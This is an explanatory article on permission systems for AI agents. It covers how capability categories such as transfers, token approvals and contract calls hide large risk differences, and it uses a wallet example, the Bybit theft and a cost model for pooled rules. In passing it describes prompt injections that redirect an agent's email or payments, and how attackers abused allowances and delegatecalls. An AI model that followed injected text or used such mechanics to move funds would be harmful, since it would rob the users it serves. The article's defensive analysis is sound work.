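# Risk differences within an AI agent's action categories: transfers, token approvals and contract calls

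## How agents receive permission to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents send email, edit files, run commands on cloud servers and move cryptocurrency. Before an action runs, a permission system applies a set of rules to allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Designers often sort actions into broad capability categories, such as "send email", "read files" or "transfer", and write one rule for each category. Two actions in the same category can put very different amounts at risk. For example, the same transfer rule can allow an agent to pay a three-dollar bill or empty the account. The problem is easiest to see in a cryptocurrency wallet, where the loss from a mistake can be measured in dollars and usually cannot be recovered, but it also arises with email, files and cloud services.

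### Tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace how that text becomes action, using the example of a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The program around the model, called the runtime, assembles a list of messages from the user's request, the agent's stored memory (such as the user's location) and descriptions of the available tools. The model reads the list and returns a structured response. If the response contains a tool request, the runtime executes it and adds the result to the list. The cycle repeats with the longer list until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

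Each such request, known as a tool call, names an operation to run and supplies its arguments, which are values such as a recipient, an amount or a file. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services. In the protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has a name, a description and an input schema that lists the arguments and their types. One sample tool, `get_weather`, takes a location, and the sample call supplies "New York". The schema fixes the form of a call but leaves its effect (what the call changes) almost entirely open. For example, another sample tool, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a database query, and its schema requires only that the query be text, so a query that reads one row and a query that deletes a whole table both satisfy it.

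### What a permission system checks

The model's request is only a proposal. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, place the security decision at the moment of the tool call and describe the call by seven things:

- the chain of people and programs whose authority the agent is using
- the operation
- the target
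- the arguments
- the scope of the authority that the user passed on
- the time and session
- the evidence of where the content behind the request came from

A crude permission check covers little more than the operation's name. Checking the agent's identity alone is also not enough, because knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may take that action for that user.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks commands against deny, ask and allow rules that its users write. According to Anthropic's documentation, it goes through the rules in that order and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are. If a user denies all commands that begin with `aws` (Amazon's cloud service) and then allows one harmless `aws` command that lists files, the program blocks that command too. A broad denial in this system cannot have exceptions, so it matters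 how broadly the user defines the category when writing the rule.

Anthropic also notes that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. This matters because of prompt injection, in which text inside an email or a web page acts on the model like an instruction from the user. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override any safety guidance that exists only as instructions to the model. A check in separate code does not have that weakness, though it can have others. In all four agents they examined, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so the two were less separate than they appeared.

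An ask rule triggers human review, in which a person allows or stops a proposed action. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the agent's software show that person the arguments before sending the call. It requires servers to validate tool inputs and control access to tools.

### Why designers use broad categories

It would be easy to treat broad categories as laziness, but there are decent reasons for them.

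One reason to have few permission rules is that rules contain mistakes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, because a flaw that gives unwanted access does not show up in normal use, when people don't try improper routes. Somebody has to find the flaw by reading the rules, and a dozen rules take less reading than several hundred.

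Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be psychologically acceptable. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains this to mean that the interface should match the user's own picture of what needs protecting, and adds that people will not specify protections correctly in terms that make no sense to them. Most people can answer the prompt "Allow this agent to send email?", but many may struggle with a form that asks for permitted domains, attachment types and daily counts.

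Broad rules also mean fewer prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click through so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it might seem, because Anthropic published it to support a product that replaces manual review. The company also acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. Still, at that rate a user answers about 33 prompts for each refusal, which gives designers a reason to ask less often.

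The last reason is stability. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Nobody can write a new rule for each of them, but a rule for "read files" still works when a server adds another way to read a file. Categories also let separate organisations cooperate. An email provider and the maker of an agent can both implement a short fixed label such as `email.send`. But the review finds no widely adopted vocabulary for a task's purpose or a delegation's limits.

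The drawback of this stability is that an agent's grant, the set of permissions it holds at a given time, can expand without anyone changing a rule, because a new tool falls under an old label. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend a fresh decision whenever a tool or its schema changes.

### The parts of a wallet

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. Each balance on it belongs to an address, a string of characters that software derives from a pair of cryptographic keys. According to Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, a person needs only a key pair to obtain an address. A wallet is software that manages the keys. The owner signs a transaction with the private key, and the network checks the signature but cannot tell whether the owner, a thief or an agent produced it.

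Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes the private key as a bearer asset, meaning whoever holds it controls the funds, and stresses that a finalised transaction cannot be undone. The survey contrasts this with a web request for the weather, where an error does little harm. The contrast is somewhat unfair, since some actions outside blockchains, such as sending an email, are also irreversible. But it holds for most everyday payments, because a bank can sometimes freeze or reverse a payment and a blockchain cannot.

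Agents take these actions through ordinary tool calls. Marino and Juels cite AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that gives agents tools to create wallets, transfer tokens and put new programs on a blockchain.

Such a program is a smart contract. It has functions that users can call, and it can hold and send assets according to its code. A token is an asset that a smart contract tracks, such as a digital dollar. Most interchangeable tokens on Ethereum, the largest blockchain of this kind, follow a standard called ERC-20. The contract behind each one is essentially a table of addresses and balances, and a transfer lowers one balance and raises another.

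A token approval is a transaction that lets another address spend the owner's tokens later. It has nothing to do with human review, despite the name. An agent can send a token approval that no person has looked at, and a person can review a transfer that involves no token approval at all. The mechanism has two steps:

1. The owner calls the token contract's `approve` function with two arguments, a spender and an amount. No tokens move. The contract records the amount, which is the spender's allowance.
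2. At some later time the spender calls `transferFrom`. The contract compares the requested amount with the allowance, moves the tokens to whatever recipient the spender has named, and normally reduces the allowance by the same amount.

If an owner with 1,000 tokens gives an exchange an allowance of 200 and the exchange takes 150, the owner has 850 tokens left and the exchange can still take 50. The owner signs only once, to grant the allowance. Allowances exist because an exchange contract has to collect one token and deliver another in a single transaction, and it needs permission to move the owner's tokens.

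A contract call is a transaction that runs a function of a smart contract. Token transfers and token approvals are technically contract calls too, since they run functions of the token's contract. When a permission system lists "contract call" as a separate category, that category generally covers all other calls, including trades, loans, deposits, votes and any custom functions a developer has written.

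A contract call reaches the wallet as encoded data that is hard for people to read. On Ethereum, the first four bytes identify the function, and software computes them from the function's name and argument types. The encoded arguments follow, usually in blocks of 32 bytes. The functions `transfer` and `approve` both take an address and a number, so a transfer of 50 tokens to an address and an approval of 50 tokens for the same address are both 68 bytes long and differ only in the first four bytes. A person looking at the raw data can hardly tell them apart, but software that has the function definitions can.

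With an ordinary account, a valid signature from the key is enough to authorize any transaction. A rule in the agent's runtime therefore applies only to calls that pass through that runtime, and anyone who obtains the key can bypass it. A smart account is a wallet that is itself a program on the blockchain. Algithami explains that standards such as ERC-4337 separate the authority to make a transaction from possession of the key, so the account can run its own rules first. For example, it might accept a second key for the agent and limit that key to 100 dollars a day. The limit applies wherever the request comes from, as long as the account's code has no flaw and the agent cannot change the rules.

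### Least privilege and its levels

All such limits serve the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They noted that it also helps with audits, because fewer programs can have misused any given privilege.

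Two of their other principles make it workable. The first is that access should be off by default. If the designer of a list of permissions forgets a case, the system refuses a legitimate action and somebody soon complains, but a gap in a list of prohibitions lets through an action that should have been blocked, and this may go unnoticed. The second is that the system should check every access rather than rely on an earlier answer.

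For an agent, "the least set of privileges" can mean several things, depending on where the limit sits.

- **Visible tools.** A server that follows the Model Context Protocol may show an agent only the tools that its permissions cover. Hiding a tool does not replace a check, because the server still has to refuse a call to a tool that it did not list.
- **The call.** The agent can see the tool, and the system decides each time whether this use of it may run.
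- **The arguments.** The agent may send tokens, but only to these recipients and only up to this amount.
- **The data.** This level concerns what the agent may read and where the content may go afterwards. Surapani and colleagues list among their threats an agent that combines a permitted read with a permitted way to send. Neither permission looks alarming by itself, and together they can carry a private file out of the company.
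- **The sub-agent.** Some agents start other agents to do part of a task. A sub-agent whose job is to summarise documents should not inherit the right to change them. Surapani and colleagues call this narrowing attenuation, and warn that it often fails to happen, since each handover tends to lose part of the original instruction.

### What a category leaves open

Capability categories mostly work at the first two of these levels. They determine which operations an agent can run, but much of the risk lies in the arguments passed to those operations.

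Under OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act in a user's account at another service, a permission takes the form of a scope. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the task, the recipient or any limit on the content. If a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to the finance team, a prompt injection might lead it to send the report to a stranger instead. A provider that checks only whether the agent holds `email.send` would allow either email.

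A wallet permission can be narrower than this and have the same gap. Suppose a permission lets an agent call `approve` on the contract of a single digital dollar, for an account that holds 5,000 of them. The agent could give a well-known exchange an allowance of 20, enough for a small trade, or give an unknown address an allowance of 5,000. The permission covers both calls because they run the same function on the same contract. Neither call moves money out of the account. In the second case, the loss comes later, when the unknown address calls `transferFrom` in a transaction that does not pass through the agent's permission system.

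## How risk differs within transfer, token approval and contract call

Suppose a company lets an agent run a wallet holding 100,000 USDC, a token whose issuer backs each unit with a dollar. The wallet is a smart account whose owner can hand control to another address. The agent may send transfers, token approvals and contract calls, and the permission system has one rule for each category. Nine actions, three from each category, show how much those rules allow.

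### Nine calls and their exposure

The table below shows the most the wallet could lose from each call if the call were an error or the result of a prompt injection. The immediate loss is what the wallet loses when the transaction runs. The later loss is what other people could take afterwards, either by using a power the call gave them or through a flaw in a contract the call put money into. Amounts are in USDC and exclude network fees and changes in market price. A verified contract is one whose address the company has checked with the exchange.

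| Call | Immediate loss | Largest later loss | Who can act afterwards | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: transfer 40 to a known supplier | 40 | None | Nobody | No, but the supplier may refund it |
| T2: transfer 40 to a new address | 40 | None | Nobody | No |
| T3: transfer 90,000 to a new address | 90,000 | None | Nobody | No |
| A1: approve 500 for a verified exchange contract | None | 500 | The exchange contract, or anyone who exploits a flaw in it | Yes, until someone spends the allowance |
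| A2: approve an unlimited amount for the same contract | None | 100,000 and all future USDC deposits | The same as A1 | Yes, for whatever is still in the wallet |
| A3: approve an unlimited amount for an unknown contract | None | 100,000 and all future USDC deposits | Whoever controls the contract | Yes, if the owner acts first |
| C1: deposit 1,000 in a vault that the wallet owns | None | 1,000 | The wallet, or anyone who exploits a flaw in the vault | Yes, by withdrawing |
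| C2: swap 1,000 for another token with at most 1% loss | 10 | None | Nobody | No, though the agent can swap back at a further cost |
| C3: hand the wallet's ownership to another address | None | Everything in the wallet, now and in future | The new owner | Only if the new owner agrees |

The entries for C1 and C2 assume that the agent first approved exactly 1,000 USDC for the vault or exchange and the call used all of it. If the agent had approved an unlimited amount, the exposure in A2 would continue after the deposit or swap.

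Five of the nine calls cause no loss when they run, and one of them is C3, the most dangerous call in the table. A permission system that ranked calls by the money they move would put C3 below a $40 payment to a regular supplier.

### Transfers

The risk of a transfer depends mostly on the amount. T3 puts 2,250 times as much money at risk as T1, although both are transfers that use the same function. A completed transfer gives the recipient no further power over the wallet, so a single call can lose no more than the amount sent. Repeated calls can lose more, and 2,500 transfers of 40 USDC would empty the wallet.

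T1 and T2 have the same worst case in dollars, but they differ in how likely it is and in what the company can do about it. An attacker who steers an agent with a prompt injection wants the money sent to his own address, which the wallet has usually never dealt with. A supplier who receives 40 dollars by mistake can also send it back. But every supplier's address is new at first, and most first payments are presumably honest, so a rule that blocked all new addresses would stop a lot of ordinary business.

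The company that issues USDC can freeze tokens at an address, which sometimes helps after a large theft. But a wallet owner cannot order a freeze and is very unlikely to get one for a loss of 40 dollars.

Agents can also pay without sending the transaction themselves. Under x402, a payment protocol from Coinbase, the agent signs an authorization that fixes the recipient, the amount and a time limit, and a third party submits it to the blockchain. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 26,653 USDC authorizations, most of them made through x402, on Coinbase's Base network and found that 98.7% followed a path that let anyone holding the signature submit it.

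The token contract enforces the recipient and the amount, so a stranger who obtained the signature for T1 could only use it to pay the supplier. However, the signature does not identify the order, so the merchant might count the payment towards a different order at the same price. The wallet's exposure is still 40 dollars, and no allowance remains afterwards.

### How an allowance creates later risk

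When a wallet sets an allowance, the token contract does not compare the amount with the wallet's balance, so even an empty wallet can approve a million USDC. The balance matters only when the spender withdraws tokens, because a withdrawal has to fit within both the allowance and the balance. At any given moment, the most that the spender can take is therefore:

`exposure = min(remaining allowance, current balance)`

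The exposure in A1 is 500 USDC, and it stays at 500 if the company deposits another 50,000. Software usually sets an unlimited approval to the largest number the contract can store, which has 78 digits and in practice never runs out. The exposure in A2 and A3 therefore always equals the balance, which is 100,000 USDC today and would be 150,000 after the deposit. If the spender empties the wallet in March and the company refills it in April, the spender can empty it again.

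USDC keeps a steady price, so only deposits increase the exposure. With other tokens, a rise in price can also increase it. Marino and Juels describe an AI agent called Terminal of Truths whose holding of the token GOAT grew to be worth more than a million dollars. An unlimited GOAT allowance, granted while the holding was worth little, would still have covered the entire holding at that higher value.

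An ordinary allowance also has no end date, so the spender can wait until the balance is large before withdrawing. To cancel the allowance, the owner sends another token approval with the amount set to zero. This works only if the network processes it before the spender's next withdrawal. In A3, the owner would first have to notice the problem.

You et al. tested these properties in a local test environment, using a copy of the contract code that USDC uses on Base. They generated 300 random payment orders for each of 12 ways to pay. For each order, they ran an honest payment and then a series of attacks in which the attacker controlled the spender. With an allowance for the exact amount, the contract stopped the spender from taking more than that amount, but not from sending the money to the attacker or taking it after the payment deadline. With an unlimited allowance, the spender could also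 take more than the agreed amount, and could take more again 30 days after the deadline.

All 300 orders gave the same outcome in each test. The tests therefore show what the code permits, but they do not measure how often spenders abuse it. They also clarify A1, which is easy to misread. Approving 500 USDC for an exchange limits the loss to 500 USDC, but it does not ensure that the exchange receives the money.

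An agent can create an allowance without sending a transaction. Under the ERC-2612 standard, the owner signs a message known as a permit, and anyone can submit it before a deadline to set the allowance. The deadline applies only to submitting the permit, so the spender can still use the allowance after it passes. In one test in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a program submitted a permit at once, then moved 285.09 USDC to an attacker's address 31.9 days after the signature and 30 days after the underlying payment order had expired. A check for balance changes at the time of signing would have found none.

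### Unlimited approvals in practice

The best count of unlimited approvals runs only to the end of July 2021. In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) examined every Ethereum transaction up to then and found 25.4 million token approvals, of which 15.2 million (60%) were unlimited. By their own risk measure, applied to three large digital-dollar tokens including USDC, 22% of users had a high risk of losing approved tokens.

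Most of these users probably never chose an unlimited amount. All 22 blockchain applications that Wang and colleagues examined requested unlimited approval. Only 5 of the 31 application and wallet interfaces they examined let users change the amount, and only 3 explained what a token approval does. An agent that signs whatever transaction a website prepares would accept the same default. The figures may have changed since 2021, and they count approvals rather than money, so an unlimited approval from an empty wallet counts as much as one from a full wallet.

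There is a reasonable case for the unlimited default, because without it a person who trades on the same exchange every week would have to pay a network fee and click through an extra step each time. The case is weaker for an agent, which can send the extra approval without bothering anyone, and on cheaper networks the fee is small. Wang and colleagues recommend approving only the amount needed and spending it promptly, but only 0.2% of the roughly 1.5 million cases of user behaviour they analysed followed that practice.

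The losses they collected also show the difference between A2 and A3, which have the same worst case in the table. A site called UniCat is an example of A3, where the spender is dishonest from the start. In 2020 it promised high returns to people who deposited a token called UNI, then used a hidden function to take more than $140,000 worth. Users who had deposited only part of their UNI could lose the rest too, because their unlimited approvals covered all of it.

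Furucombo was a legitimate service, closer to the exchange in A2. In February 2021 an attacker exploited a mistake in its setup and stole more than $15 million worth of tokens that users had approved for it. Checking Furucombo's identity would not have helped, because users had approved the contract they intended to. Smaller allowances would have limited the losses, because an attacker who takes over an honest spender can take only what users have approved for that spender.

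An agent may also send A3 while trying to send A1 or A2. In December 2021, attackers altered the website of Badger, another legitimate service, so that it asked visitors to approve the attackers' addresses instead of Badger's. Visitors had good reason to trust Badger, and the attack caused losses of 120 million dollars.

### Why "contract call" is the widest category

The ERC-20 standard gives transfers and token approvals a fixed meaning. The effect of any other contract call depends on the code of the contract that receives it, and anyone can publish a contract. One call can trigger calls to other contracts, so a single transaction may move tokens, create an allowance and change who controls the wallet.

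C1 shows why the amount is a poor guide to risk in this category. The wallet's balance drops by 1,000 USDC, as it would in a transfer, but the company can withdraw the money from its own vault. The remaining risk is a flaw in the vault's code. If a prompt injection replaced the vault's address with that of a similar contract controlled by an attacker, the company would lose all 1,000 USDC, even though the function and the amount could stay the same.

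C2 carries a different risk, and the limit in the call contains most of it. Algithami explains that other traders can see a transaction while it waits to run and can profit by placing their own orders around it. Suppose the agent submits a swap of 1,000 USDC for ether, the main currency of Ethereum. A trader who sees the waiting swap buys ether first, which pushes up the price. The agent's swap then runs at the higher price, and the trader sells the ether at a profit. With a 1% limit, the exchange contract cancels the swap if the agent would receive ether worth less than 990 dollars. Without a limit, the agent could lose much more.

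Even this limit depends on a good price estimate. The transaction expresses it as a minimum number of tokens, which the agent's software calculates beforehand from a quoted price. If the quote is wrong, the agent can lose far more than 1% without breaching the limit. A preview is not fully reliable either, because a simulated result can differ from the real one when it depends on conditions that change before the transaction runs (Hu, He and Wang, 2025, *Wallet Probe*).

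C3 can be the simplest of the three calls. A typical function for changing ownership takes only the new owner's address, so the encoded call is 36 bytes long, about half the length of a token transfer. The call moves no tokens, but the new owner can then make any transfer or token approval that the old owner could, and can remove any spending limits that the smart account enforced.

This makes C3 worse than A3. The unlimited allowance in A3 exposes only the wallet's USDC, and the company can still cancel it or move the remaining USDC somewhere safe, but it can do neither after C3.

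### The Bybit theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record began when people who thought they were making a transfer signed a contract call that took over a wallet.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, was moving ether from a cold wallet, kept offline between uses, to a hot wallet connected to the internet. Bybit (2025) described the move that day as a scheduled, routine transfer. The cold wallet was a smart account that ran on software from the provider Safe, and at least three people had to sign each transaction.

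The attackers reached Bybit through Safe. The MSMT, a group of eleven countries that monitors sanctions against North Korea, reported in October 2025 that North Korean hackers had targeted a Safe developer with fraudulent emails, probably posing as recruiters and sending malicious code as a job test. The hackers used the access they gained to alter the code behind Safe's web page. Bybit said two outside forensic firms found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, which fits the MSMT's account.

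Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the altered code what happened when a Bybit signer used the page:

1. The code checked whether the wallet and the signer belonged to Bybit. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the real transfer and put a different transaction in its place.
3. It sent the substitute to the signer's wallet for a signature.
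4. It restored the details of the real transfer on the page and kept the signature for the substitute.

According to the MSMT, the page made the signers think they were authorizing a routine internal transfer. The signing devices received the substitute, so in principle a signer could have noticed the difference. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers did not verify the full details on the hardware device. But Rivas and colleagues reproduced the two requests and found that they looked only slightly different and that the important data was not human-readable.

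The substitute called a function named `transfer`, with an address and the amount 0 as its arguments. The call's first four bytes matched those of an ordinary token transfer. But the function belonged to a contract the attackers had written, and the wallet ran it through a *delegatecall*, which runs another contract's code on the wallet's own stored data. In a normal call, that code could have changed only its own contract's stored data.

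The attackers' function copied the address from the call into the wallet's first storage slot. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* explains that this slot held the address of the program the wallet ran. From then on, the wallet ran a program the attackers controlled.

That transaction moved no money, but the attackers then emptied the wallet, taking 401,347 ether and other assets. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. According to the MSMT, the thieves had converted all of it into ordinary currency by September 2025.

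The Bybit signers thought they were sending money to their own company, but they signed a call with the same effect as C3. A permission system that sorted calls by function name would have labelled it a transfer, and its amount of 0 would have passed any spending limit. A rule against delegatecalls would have stopped it. But Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had used a delegatecall for a genuine token transfer five weeks earlier, on 14 January, which the rule would also have blocked.

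The Bybit theft may not have been the first of its kind. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about 230 million dollars from a wallet that required four signatures. The MSMT reports that security researchers suspect the WazirX signers also authorized a change to the wallet's contract, thinking they were making a token transfer. That explanation is less certain than the one for Bybit because investigators have the altered code from the Bybit theft.

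### What the case implies for agents

Bybit's signers were people, so the theft is evidence about contract calls rather than about AI agents. Still, an agent that relied on Safe's web page would have received the same false description. An agent might have done better than the human signers if its software had decoded the final transaction data outside the compromised page and checked more than the function's name. The theft also suggests that human review alone is not enough to make an agent's contract calls safe, since several people reviewed and authorized this one.

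The technical consequences of the nine calls are better established than the chance that an agent running a wallet will make the wrong one. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study financial agents that send transactions without a person reviewing each one. They identify 12 ways in which a failure in one part of such a system can cause harm in another. For example, a prompt injection that affects the agent's reasoning can lead to an unauthorized payment from its wallet. They describe some of the 12 as more speculative because few published works demonstrate them directly.

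### A parallel in file sharing

Suppose another agent manages a company's documents and has a single permission to edit them, which lets it save a new version of the budget or share the budget with someone outside the company. An employee can undo a save if the storage service keeps old versions. Sharing leaves the file's contents unchanged, but the outsider can still open it next month, after the finance team has added everyone's salary. If the agent shared the whole folder, the outsider can also read any files added to it later.

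Sharing resembles an unlimited token approval because the access extends to whatever the owner adds later. It is harder to undo than an unused allowance, which the owner can cancel without loss, because an outsider who has already downloaded a file still has the copy after the owner stops sharing it.

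## What it costs to put unlike actions under one rule

A permission system with one rule for token approvals has to treat A1, a 500 USDC allowance for a verified exchange, the same way as A3, an unlimited allowance for an unknown contract. If the rule allows both, approvals like A3 will sooner or later empty the company's wallet. If it sends both to human review, the company pays people to review many harmless calls like A1. Separate rules would save some of that money.

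### The pooling cost

Suppose a category contains several types of call, and the agent makes `n_i` calls of type `i` each month. The system's decision `d` on each call is to allow, review or block it. Let `c(i,d)` be the expected cost of one call of type `i` under decision `d`. This includes the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, the cost of any review, and the business the company loses when a rule stops a legitimate call.

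With a single rule, the company has to pick one decision for the whole category, so it adds up the cost of each decision over all the calls and takes the lowest total. With separate rules, it takes the cheapest decision for each type and then adds up. The difference is the cost of pooling:

`pooling cost = min over d of Σ n_i c(i,d) − Σ n_i min over d of c(i,d)`

The extra cost of a single rule can never be negative, because a company with separate rules can choose the same decision for every type and so match the single rule. The extra cost is zero when one decision is the cheapest for every type that occurs, even if the types have very different losses. For example, if review is the cheapest decision both for a call that risks 1,000 dollars and for one that risks 100,000 dollars, a single rule for the two costs nothing extra.

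*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, gives a similar condition. A rule that intervenes whenever an agent uses a dangerous type of tool is optimal only if the type of tool determines both the loss that intervening would avoid and the price of intervening.

An insurer can use more detailed risk information than a permission system can. Separating customers or actions with different expected losses always makes an insurer's prices more accurate, but it helps a permission system only if the difference changes a decision.

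### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. The agent sends 100 token approvals a month, of which 97 are like A1, 2 are like A2 (an unlimited allowance for the verified exchange) and 1 is like A3. A review costs 5 dollars and is assumed, for now, to catch every bad call. Blocking a call costs an average of 50 dollars in delayed or lost business.

| Type | Calls a month | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Cost per call if allowed | Cost per call if reviewed | Cost per call if blocked |
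|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 97 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.50 | 5 | 50 |
| A2 | 2 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| A3 | 1 | 0.3 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 5 | 50 |

Allowing every call costs 30,248.50 a month (48.50 for A1, 200 for A2 and 30,000 for A3). Reviewing every call costs 500 and blocking every call costs 5,000, so the cheapest single rule is to review everything. Separate rules would allow the A1 calls and review only the other three, which would cost 48.50 + 15 = 63.50. A single rule therefore costs 436.50 a month more than separate rules.

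All of that money goes on reviewing A1 calls, since each of the 97 reviews costs 4.50 more than the loss it prevents. Separating A2 from A3 saves nothing here because review is the cheapest decision for both, even though an A3 call has 300 times the expected loss of an A2 call.

The 0.3 chance of loss for A3 is a guess, but the cost of pooling doesn't depend much on it. If the chance is 0.03, the cheapest decisions stay the same and pooling still costs 436.50.

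A company can lose far more by choosing the wrong single rule. If it has never seen a call like A3, it may decide to allow all token approvals. When two in every hundred approvals are A2 calls, allowing everything is cheaper than reviewing everything only if A3 comes up less than about once in 12,000 approvals. At 100 approvals a month, that is once in ten years, so a few months without an A3 call are weak evidence for the rule.

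Expected cost also counts one loss of $100,000 the same as 200 losses of $500. A company that would close if it lost the whole wallet should give the large loss more weight, which makes reviewing A2 and A3 even more worthwhile.

### When the labels are wrong

So far the system has always known which type of call it was looking at. Suppose instead that it mistakes A2 and A3 calls for A1 at a rate `e`, and allows them. Each mistaken A2 call costs 100 dollars instead of 5, and each mistaken A3 call costs 30,000 instead of 5. The added monthly loss is:

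`2 × 95e + 1 × 29,995e = 30,185e`

Separate rules save 436.50 dollars a month, so they are cheaper than reviewing every call only while the error rate `e` is below 436.50 / 30,185, or about 1.4%. At an error rate of 5%, they would cost about 1,573 dollars a month, more than three times as much as reviewing every call.

Errors in the other direction are much cheaper. If the system labels an A1 call as A3, the company pays for an unnecessary review, which wastes 4.50. Even if the system mislabelled every A1 call this way, the company would only be back to paying 500 a month. A labelling system that has to make some errors should therefore lean towards the more dangerous label.

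The 1.4% limit depends heavily on A3, which accounts for over 99% of the added loss. If the chance of loss from A3 were 0.03, separate rules would stay cheaper up to an error rate of about 14%. The company can therefore estimate the cost of pooling with some confidence, but not how accurate its labels need to be.

Still, 1.4% is a demanding standard. In Xu and colleagues' expert review of 300 agent runs, the reviewed risk levels differed from the automatic ones in 7.3% of cases. That figure covers every kind of mismatch, while `e` covers only dangerous calls that the system classifies as safe, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

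### When reviewers miss bad calls

Reviewers probably won't catch every bad call, since several Bybit signers authorized the same disastrous one. If reviewers miss 10% of bad calls, a review costs 5 dollars plus a tenth of the expected loss, which comes to 5.05 dollars for A1, 15 for A2 and 3,005 for A3.

If the company keeps the same decisions as before, reviewing everything costs 3,524.85 a month and separate rules cost 3,083.50. Pooling therefore adds 441.35 a month, barely more than it does with perfect reviewers, and the highest tolerable labelling error rises only to about 1.6%. Almost all of the cost under both arrangements comes from the one A3 call, which goes to the same fallible reviewer either way.

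But review is no longer the best decision for A3, because it costs 3,005 dollars and blocking costs only 50. With separate rules, the company can block A3, review A2 and allow A1, for 128.50 dollars a month. With a single rule, it can't block A3 without also blocking 97 harmless calls. The pooling cost rises to 3,396.35 dollars, and separate rules stay cheaper until the labelling error reaches about 11%.

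Unreliable reviewers strengthen the case for finer classes, at least when some calls are so dangerous that the company would rather refuse them outright. This is a little surprising, because sending everything to a person seems cautious when nobody trusts the labels.

### Evidence from recorded agent runs

Xu and colleagues compared a coarse rule with a finer one on 1,000 recorded runs of programming agents. The coarse rule triggered an intervention whenever a run included a delete, database or financial action. The finer rule triggered one only if the estimated loss it would avoid was greater than its cost. That estimate depended on the customer's assets as well as the agent's actions. For example, a customer who used an agent only to look things up had average assets of $2,000 at stake and a review cost of $20, while a financial firm had $250,000 at stake and a review cost of $220.

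The finer rule intervened in fewer runs than the coarse rule (18.8% versus 25.7%) and also reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from $5,018 to $3,069.

That result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. No insurer has a large record of claims caused by AI agents, so the paper calculates losses from scenarios based on public incidents. The finer rule used these losses to decide when to intervene, and the comparison used the same losses to score it, which favours the finer rule. The paper presents its results as evidence about which policy is better, not about actual prices. Nearly all the recorded work was programming, where mistakes are often easier to reverse than a payment.

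### Cox's argument about risk matrices

Safety engineers argued about broad categories long before AI agents existed. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that gives each hazard a rating, such as low, medium or high, based on bands for its frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that these tables can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a fault he called range compression. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

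A risk matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives Cox's example of two machines that leak fuel. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both leaks arguably count as frequent, but the first is rated medium because each spill is negligible, while the second is rated high. Yet the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

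Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when more severe hazards are less frequent. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 rated high, and every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. It gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and gets a low rating because both values are below 0.5, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large.

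Wallet calls tend to consist of many small payments and a few calls that could empty the account. A capability category is cruder than a risk matrix because it treats every token approval the same, however likely or large the potential loss.

Adding severity levels doesn't remove the problem if the top level has no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil industry, describes a matrix whose worst category begins at $20 million, which puts a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion one. The paper also found that small changes to the category boundaries could greatly change which risks came first.

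### Replies to Cox

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. As the argument requires, the more severe infections were generally rarer. The matrix showed clear range compression, as the largest risk rated low was 1,000 times the smallest. But no real infection rated medium posed a smaller risk than one rated low. The researchers produced such a reversal only by adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

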